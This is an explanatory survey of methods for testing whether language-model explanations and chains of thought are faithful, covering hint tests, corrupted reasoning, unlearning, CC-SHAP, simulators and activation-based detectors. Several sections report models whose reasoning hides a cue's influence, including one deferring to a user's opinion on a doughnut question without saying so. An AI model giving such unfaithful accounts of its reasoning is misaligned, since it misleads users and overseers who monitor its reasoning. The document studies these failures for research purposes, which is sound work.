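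The second experiment is stronger. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer, *x* the plain question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, and *c* and *c*ₕ the chains of thought that the model writes for each:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

As an invented example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 when the model is given the plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question. If adding the hint while keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.30. If keeping the plain question but substituting the reasoning written under the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.55, the indirect effect is 0.45. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the measured indirect effect was reliably above zero for all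 three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer rather than only justifying one that was already settled.

But a chain of thought can influence an answer without fully explaining it. Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to argue for option A without mentioning the remark, and the argument then leads it to choose A. The answer depends on the text, and every step may be sound, but a reader would still get a false idea of how the model would have answered without the remark. Anyone who checks chains of thought for undue influence needs to know how that answer would have differed. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of what models report, and they reasonably argue that it can't measure faithfulness as a whole. Some omissions are also excusable. Parcalabescu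 and Frank point out in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that a model can't be expected to report a cue that it doesn't recognise as one.

### Damaging the chain of thought

To find out whether an answer depends on the chain of thought, researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this in four ways:

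- cutting the text short and asking for the answer at that point
- adding a mistake and letting the model continue from there
- rewording the beginning and letting the model write the rest
- replacing the whole text with dots

If someone changes a model's reasoning about 3! to "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and the model still answers 6, its answer did not depend on the changed text. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning, however, should leave the answer the same.

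Parcalabescu and Frank object that ignoring the text is a sign of unfaithfulness only if the model needed the text to answer. Lanham and colleagues found that a chain of thought improved accuracy only slightly, so the models could often answer from the question alone. A model that can answer that 3! is 6 without written steps can reasonably ignore a false step, and its original reasoning may still have accurately described how it reached its answer. The test may be more informative for problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps.

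Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced their text with dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and for one small model in as many as 60%. A chain of thought can therefore pass one test and fail the other, because it can influence the answer without mentioning the hint.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, extend the idea to the steps within a chain. For each step, they work out which earlier steps it logically needs, then measure how much the model's probability for that step depends on the earlier steps it doesn't need. Suppose the third step of a solution, "7 × 2 = 14", needs only the first step, which produced the 7. If the second step also affects how likely the model is to write the third, that dependence counts as unfaithful. Across mathematical and multi-step questions, answers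 with more unfaithful dependence came with greater uncertainty, but they were not consistently wrong more often. The measure may be too strict, since a model could also use an earlier step to keep its notation or wording consistent, which would not hide its reasons.

### Unlearning a step

All these changes leave the model unchanged and give it a strange text to continue. Tutek and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model. As Zaman and Srivastava describe the procedure, it takes one step from the chain of thought and trains the model to unlearn it, with a penalty for changing the model's other behaviour. The model then answers the question without writing any reasoning. If its answer changes, the step counts as faithful, and the whole chain passes if at least one step is faithful.

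The unlearning test is based on the idea that a model may use the knowledge in a step even when it doesn't write the step down, so it suits only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to texts that had failed the hint test. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the texts they could evaluate passed. By contrast, the answers of Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, were more sensitive to replacing the text with dots and less sensitive to unlearning.

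The unlearning test may be too easy to pass, because a chain of reasoning passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If unlearning any sentence had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer by accident, a chain of five steps would pass 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of the time without containing any knowledge that the model used, and longer chains would pass more often. Researchers can guard against this by unlearning irrelevant sentences as a control, much as ICE compares an explanation's words with random ones.

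### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank wanted a measure that requires no edits to the input and no judgement about what a text mentions. Their measure, CC-SHAP, computes the Shapley value of every input token twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation. Because an explanation has many tokens, they compute the input's contributions to each one and then combine them. The score is high if the same input tokens drive both the answer and the explanation. For an input of 100 tokens, the software estimates the Shapley values from 201 sampled subsets.

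Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results for the same models and data. CC-SHAP agreed most with the insertion test. Chat models scored higher than their base models. They could neither detect nor rule out an effect of model size, which is compatible with the clear trend that Siegel and colleagues later found in a much larger collection. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) also found disagreement when they studied explanations as examples in prompts. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, they ranked self-explanations by two faithfulness metrics, which often ranked different ones higher.

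Parcalabescu and Frank regard CC-SHAP as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but even that is doubtful. To be readable, an explanation has to name the people and things in the question, so those names may affect its wording more than they affected the answer. For example, the answer "no" might depend almost entirely on one "not", while the explanation draws on the whole question. The input words would then contribute differently to the answer and the explanation, even if the explanation were correct.

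### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank also argue more generally that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with other outputs, or at most with inputs, and not with the process inside the model, so they measure only whether the model is consistent with itself. A model could use different parameters to answer and to explain and still produce answers and explanations that always agree, or use the same parameters for both and contradict itself. Examining the model's internals wouldn't show whether an explanation is faithful either, because nobody has established how similar the processes of answering and explaining must be.

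The argument is right that passing a self-consistency test doesn't prove an explanation true, but failing one can still show that an explanation is false. If adding a professor's opinion changes the answer and the model then writes that the opinion played no role, its statement is false, and we can tell without knowing anything about its parameters. An explanation that merely omits the opinion is harder to judge, as Zaman and Srivastava's reply shows, but the experiment still establishes that the opinion influenced the answer.

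Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat self-consistency as a goal in its own right. They define a faithful self-description as one that agrees with the model's behaviour across many inputs, and they propose training models for this agreement. If a model claims to ignore users' opinions but is swayed by them, training can make it either admit the influence or resist it. Either change would remove the contradiction, and resisting would also improve the answers. This definition doesn't require a self-description to describe the model's internal process, which is a real drawback for anyone who wants to know how a model works but matters much less to a user who wants to know what it will do.

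### Letting another model predict the behaviour

If an explanation is meant to agree with a model's behaviour, a natural test is whether someone who reads it can predict the model's other answers. Researchers have asked people to make these predictions, and Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used another language model, the *simulator*. It receives a question with a cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts that model's answer to the same question without the cue. A second simulator receives the answer but not the reasoning. The difference between their results shows how much the reasoning helps, so the explanation gets no credit for the simulator's own knowledge of the subject.

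Accuracy would be misleading here. Some cues changed only 16% of the answers, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts instead used

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

where recall is the share of changed answers that the simulator recognises, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers that it correctly leaves alone. Always predicting "no change" gives a recall of 0 and so a G-mean of 0.

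The researchers also used the test for training. When the simulator predicted wrongly, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence until the simulator predicted correctly. The model then trained on the rewritten text. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on pairs of sentences from SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while the simulator wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3% of unaffected cases. In one example, a user asked whether eating her husband's last doughnut was unacceptable and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model's answer followed her opinion, but its reasoning didn't mention the influence. After training, the model argued that the act was inconsiderate and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

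The model still deferred to the user, but its text now showed this. Prompting for faithful reasoning helped much less than training. For Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, the best prompt described the test to the model, but the G-mean was still 25 points lower than after training. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer made almost no difference. Size alone didn't help either, since Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both had a G-mean of about 35% before training. So the steady improvement with size on inserted adjectives doesn't extend to disclosing a cue's influence.

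The gains were narrow. Training hardly helped with cues *against* an answer, such as a label marking an option as incorrect, where the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also tried more varied changes, such as asking for the least likely option, and training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning becoming more informative. Training on cues did not carry over to these varied questions either. The model seems to have learned to report a certain kind of influence rather than to describe its reasoning in general, though such reports are still valuable to someone watching for that influence.

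### Comparing the text with internal activity

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is a reason to compare explanations with what happens inside the model, and several groups did so in 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models with up to 9 billion parameters answer questions both directly and after a chain of thought. Using a sparse autoencoder, they recorded which features were active at the moment of answering in each case. They then removed the features that both cases shared from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

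Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features)

Removing the shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of features that were active in only one run. The amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of the size of this effect, since high overlap made a large effect only 8% more likely than average. This supports the distinction between consistency and faithfulness, because a model can use many of the same features in both runs without those features determining the answer.

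Δp is also limited because it does not use the text of the chain of thought. It shows that reasoning first and answering directly involve some of the same decisive features, but the model might need some of these for any answer of that kind, regardless of what is in its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues described the decisive features in words, they found that the chain of thought did not always mention them. Similarly, Zaman and Srivastava decoded a model's intermediate activity into its most likely words and found words related to the professor at points where the chain of thought never mentioned one.

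*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that tries to detect unfaithful reasoning while the model is writing it. The method translates each layer's activity into the words that this activity makes the model more likely to produce, and tracks how those words change from the beginning of the text to the end. In faithful reasoning, words about the question's context stayed prominent, and words about checking increased towards the end. In unfaithful reasoning, the context words faded early, and words for explaining and reporting became dominant. For a Qwen3 model, a simple classifier trained on such patterns had an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 across five datasets, compared with 0.575 for a language model that judged only the text and 0.5 for guessing.

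The model's internal activity therefore contains information about faithfulness that a reader of the text would miss. But the classifier learned from chains of thought already labeled "faithful" or "unfaithful", so it can be no more trustworthy than those labels.

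## How well the faithfulness metrics themselves perform

Most toolkits offer several explanation methods, and these often explain the same prediction differently. Faithfulness metrics are supposed to help users choose between the methods, but the metrics also disagree with each other, so researchers have started to test the metrics.

### How much the methods disagree

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) used AllenNLP to train an LSTM and DistilBERT on five text datasets. They explained 500 predictions per dataset with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input) and two versions of SHAP. They used Kendall's τ to compare how the methods ranked the tokens.

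The average τ between methods was 0.43 for the LSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected for random rankings. On IMDB reviews, LIME and integrated gradients agreed fairly well for the LSTM (0.65) but hardly at all for DistilBERT (0.11).

Rank correlations can exaggerate disagreement between methods, because tiny differences between unimportant words count as much as large ones. Suppose one method scores four words 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and another scores them 0.90, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Both give the first word nearly all the weight, yet Kendall's τ is 0. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) therefore recommends Pearson correlation, which is above 0.99 in this example.

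Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they would count as disagreement. Almost all of them regularly used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared mostly about the top five to ten features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned this into six measures, of which the simplest is

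feature agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists / *k*

*Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position, *sign agreement* only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* only those with the same position and sign. Suppose one method's top three features are "outstanding" (+), "7/10" (+) and "but" (−), and another's are "7/10" (+), "outstanding" (+) and "but" (+). Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement 2/3, rank agreement 1/3 and signed rank agreement 0. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

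For an LSTM that classified news by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explanation methods. Even the closely related gradient and gradient × input methods shared only 61% of their top 11 words. Two random rankings would share about 25%, since 11 words were a quarter of an average text. Explanation methods also disagree on models that write text. On the news summaries in *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), attention and LIME put 54% of pairs of ranked items in the same order, close to the 50% expected by chance.

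Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they chose a version of SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient × input only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested using a metric. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, is based on 12 of these 14 people.

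### Why agreement would not prove faithfulness

Even if the methods agreed, they could still be wrong. For the capped sum min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), the gradient and single deletions both give each input zero importance, although together the inputs determine the output. Methods can also agree because they are mathematically related. On film-review sentences, the highest rank correlation (Kendall's τ) that Neely and colleagues found was 0.97, between integrated gradients and a version of SHAP based on integrated gradients.

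Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions, as integrated gradients and the gradient do for the capped sum. Neely and colleagues similarly argue that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. They conclude that researchers should stop judging a method by its agreement with others, which is how Jain and Wallace had judged attention.

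*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models on which explanation methods agree more. Developers would then not have to choose between methods, but the explanations would describe a different model, and the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation of it.

### Diagnosticity

Faithfulness metrics can disagree about which explanation method is best. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the example of a classifier's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME last of four explanation methods and leave-one-out first. The two swapped places under another metric, the share of words that must be removed to change the label.

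To find out which metrics deserve trust, Chan and colleagues defined *diagnosticity*. If *u* is a more faithful explanation than *v*, the diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that F also scores *u* as more faithful:

D(F) = P(F prefers *u* to *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v*)

To estimate it, researchers collect many such pairs and count how often the metric rates the right explanation as more faithful. Chan and colleagues generated *u* with a randomly chosen explanation method and gave every word in *v* a random score between 0 and 1. They tested six metrics on 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

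| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average runs of the model per explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of importance with probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
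| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and need few runs of the model. The last metric did so badly because its score can only be 0 or 1. Removing one word seldom changes the label, so both explanations usually get a 0, and a tie counts as a failure.

The method assumes that real explanations are nearly always more faithful than random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if this is false for at most a share ε of pairs, the estimate is off by at most ε. But they assume ε is small without measuring it, and measuring it would require an already reliable test of faithfulness. ε may not be small, since Basu and Chakraborty later found that some explanations do worse than random words. If ε were 0.2, the true diagnosticity of comprehensiveness on BERT could be anywhere from 57% to 97%,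 and its three-point lead over sufficiency would be too small to show which metric is better.

Two further features of the design favour removal metrics. Leave-one-out and LIME, two of the methods that supplied the real explanations, work by removing words, so they should score well on a metric that also removes words, even if they don't reveal the model's reasons. Recognising random scores is also much easier than choosing between SHAP and integrated gradients, which is the choice a toolkit's user wants to make.

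Diagnosticity also varies with details of the test. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) used the same definition with normalised versions of the two metrics on four datasets. Diagnosticity was only 0.39 for comprehensiveness and 0.35 for sufficiency. The paper's version of comprehensiveness sets every negative drop in probability to zero, which may have produced many ties. With the paper's soft removal, the figures rose to 0.53 and 0.46, which still hardly justifies using either metric to check a single explanation.

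### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Random scores can't serve as the unfaithful case for written explanations, because a random string of words isn't an explanation at all. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found a better comparison. They edit what a model takes to be true, in two different ways that lead to the same answer:

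1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make one version of the model believe that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no".
3. Pair the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" with the explanation "Rihanna is a lawyer". Each is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other.
4. Apply a faithfulness metric to both explanations, using only the first version of the model, and check whether the researcher explanation gets the higher score.

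Zaman and Srivastava call the share of explanation pairs that a metric gets right its *causal diagnosticity*. Both explanations in a pair are fluent and support the same answer, so a metric can't succeed just by rewarding plausible text. In the main experiments, they made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote explanations to fit those edits instead of using ones the model produced.

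They used four tasks. The first was checking facts, as in the example. In the analogy task, a model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". The analogy holds because both cities are capitals or, if an edit has moved the capitals, only because both are cities in those countries. In the counting task, the model counts, for instance, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture. The fourth task was answering questions that require several steps of reasoning.

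Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. They applied CC-SHAP, which compares the input tokens that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation, both to explanations after the answer and to chains of thought. Each cell gives the result for Qwen, then for Gemma:

| Metric | Facts | Analogy | Counting | Several steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
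| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Inserted words | 0.00 for both | 0.00 for both | 0.00 for both | 0.00 for both |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
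| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Rewording it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Zaman and Srivastava report that no metric exceeds the chance level of 0.50 across all models and tasks, which is true only if just statistically significant differences count. Rewording scored above 0.50 in all eight cases, five of them significantly. Its highest score was 0.61, and even there it would misjudge about two pairs in five.

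The zeros are misleading because ties count as failures, as in Chan and colleagues' study. A metric that always ties therefore scores 0, although it never ranks the wrong explanation higher. The insertion test probably ties because neither of the prepared explanations mentions a randomly inserted word. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the dots test as yes or no, it scored 0.008 for Qwen on facts, compared with 0.82 when they measured the change in probability. The graded version is clearly more useful, but 0.50 represents chance only for metrics that rarely tie. The low graded scores are therefore more worrying than the zeros. On Gemma's counting questions, the dots test scored 0.27, so unless it often tied, it usually ranked the unfaithful explanation higher.

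The answer key is also doubtful for some tasks. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities that the edited model assigned to the two explanations, expecting the faithful one to be more probable. It nearly always was for facts, but it was in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known capitals. The analogy results, including CC-SHAP's 0.94, are therefore weak evidence about the metrics.

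Another weakness of the counting and multi-step questions is that the edits don't change the answer. One multi-step example asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The edits give Genghis Khan seven or eleven children instead of sixteen, but Caesar had three, so the answer is still "yes". A model could ignore the edit and answer from memory, in which case neither explanation would be faithful. Only the fact-checking task requires the edit to reverse the answer, so a "no" there is evidence that the model used the edit.

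Even on facts, no metric did well on both models, and the highest scores fell when the test setup changed. When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, all five metrics for chains of thought scored between 0.46 and 0.49, though less successful edits could also explain this. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the dots test fell from 0.82 to 0.48, while the rewording test stayed at 0.57. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and prepared explanations, the rewording test scored 0.75 on facts and 0.94 on counting, but only 0.40 on analogies. Scores did not generally improve with model size.

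### Training on one metric and measuring the others

If all the metrics measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should also raise its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. They had three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of thought for each question and scored these with one metric. They then trained each model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and scored the trained model on all six metrics: the four that damage or reword the text, CC-SHAP, and the unlearning test, which checks whether making the model forget a step changes its answer.

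Training on the unlearning test raised the other scores in 47 of 55 cases. Training on one of the four text-based metrics raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on one text-based metric raised another less consistently, in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions.

The metrics therefore share something, but it may not be faithfulness. Training on the science questions also made the models more accurate in every configuration, by six to eight points on average. If the models also became more confident, damaging their reasoning could cause a larger drop in probability without any change in how well the text described their reasons. Comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen chains of thought would separate these effects. The gains were small. For example, training on the dots test raised the unlearning score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to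 1, although this was 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning test directly.

The rewording metric agreed least with the others. When Sun and colleagues trained models to react to mistakes, the rewording score fell in 8 of 12 cases. That could easily happen by chance, so it is weak evidence that the metrics conflict, but there is a good reason to expect a conflict. A model scores well on rewording when its answer stays the same, and on the other three text-based metrics when its answer changes. A model that ignored its chain of thought would therefore score perfectly on rewording and fail the other three, while one that changed its answer after any disturbance would do the opposite. Neither result alone shows that the model uses the meaning of its text, so the two kinds of test should be used together.

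Merging separately trained models produced much larger gains, but again improved one score while worsening another. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, merging the version trained on shortened reasoning with the version trained on dots raised the score for shortened reasoning from 0.12 to 0.38. The rewording score moved slightly further from its ideal of 0, from −0.02 to −0.04.

Sun and colleagues say they measured how much the metrics agree under training, not whether the metrics are valid. Like explanation methods, metrics could agree because they share a fault.

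### Labels from experts and from the task

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to provide reference labels for the faithfulness of individual chains of thought. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 texts from four language models as faithful or unfaithful. They first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Shen and colleagues report high agreement for the labels after this process.

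The experts could not observe the models' reasoning, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps or a one-sided explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't judge faithfulness by reading applies here. If a model skipped a step in reaching its answer, a text that skips the same step describes its reasoning correctly. The labels may also partly reflect the quality of the reasoning. The experts labelled 52% of the texts with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Texts with wrong answers may really be unfaithful more often, but readers may also judge them more harshly because the answer is wrong.

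Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful texts with these labels, using F1 scores. On mathematics problems that Qwen 2.5 answered, the experts called 26% of the texts unfaithful. Labelling every text unfaithful would then give a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.26 × 1 / (0.26 + 1) ≈ 41%

Adding mistakes to the reasoning scored 59%, cutting it short scored 29%, and rewording it scored 21%. The best detector, at 73%, was a language model that read the text and judged its faithfulness. Such judges did best overall, but they look for much the same visible signs as the experts, so their success shows that they can imitate the experts' labels. Shen and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether those signs match what happens inside the model.

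A task can sometimes provide a better standard for evaluating a chain of thought than a reader's judgment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) use tasks that reveal which intermediate steps must have occurred. If a model can't reach an answer without first working out a certain number, a chain of thought that omits the number is incomplete, however convincing it sounds. This standard covers only steps that the model can't avoid.

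### What a user can infer from a good score

The metrics measure different but related properties. An average of their scores would be hard to interpret because a gain on one metric can hide a loss on another.

If SHAP has much better comprehensiveness than LIME on a sentence, removing the words SHAP ranks highest lowers this model's confidence much more than removing the words LIME ranks highest. This helps a user who wants to know which words the prediction depends on. It doesn't show how the model combines those words, or that SHAP will do better on another sentence.

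A faithfulness test may give a different verdict when it is repeated. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of unfaithful reasoning on 14,996 chains of thought from eight model families. Random seeds caused more than 80% of the instability in the verdicts, while changes such as rewording or translating the text caused less than 20%. Combining the results of four seeds made the verdicts considerably more stable, which is a reason to repeat a test before relying on it.

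Users can also test a metric on their own kind of model before they trust it. They could train a version with a planted cue, as in Zhou and colleagues' dry run, and check whether the metric scores an explanation that marks the cue higher than one that marks other words. This tests diagnosticity with the better explanation known beforehand. If the metric often scores the wrong explanation higher, its scores are a poor reason to choose one method over another.
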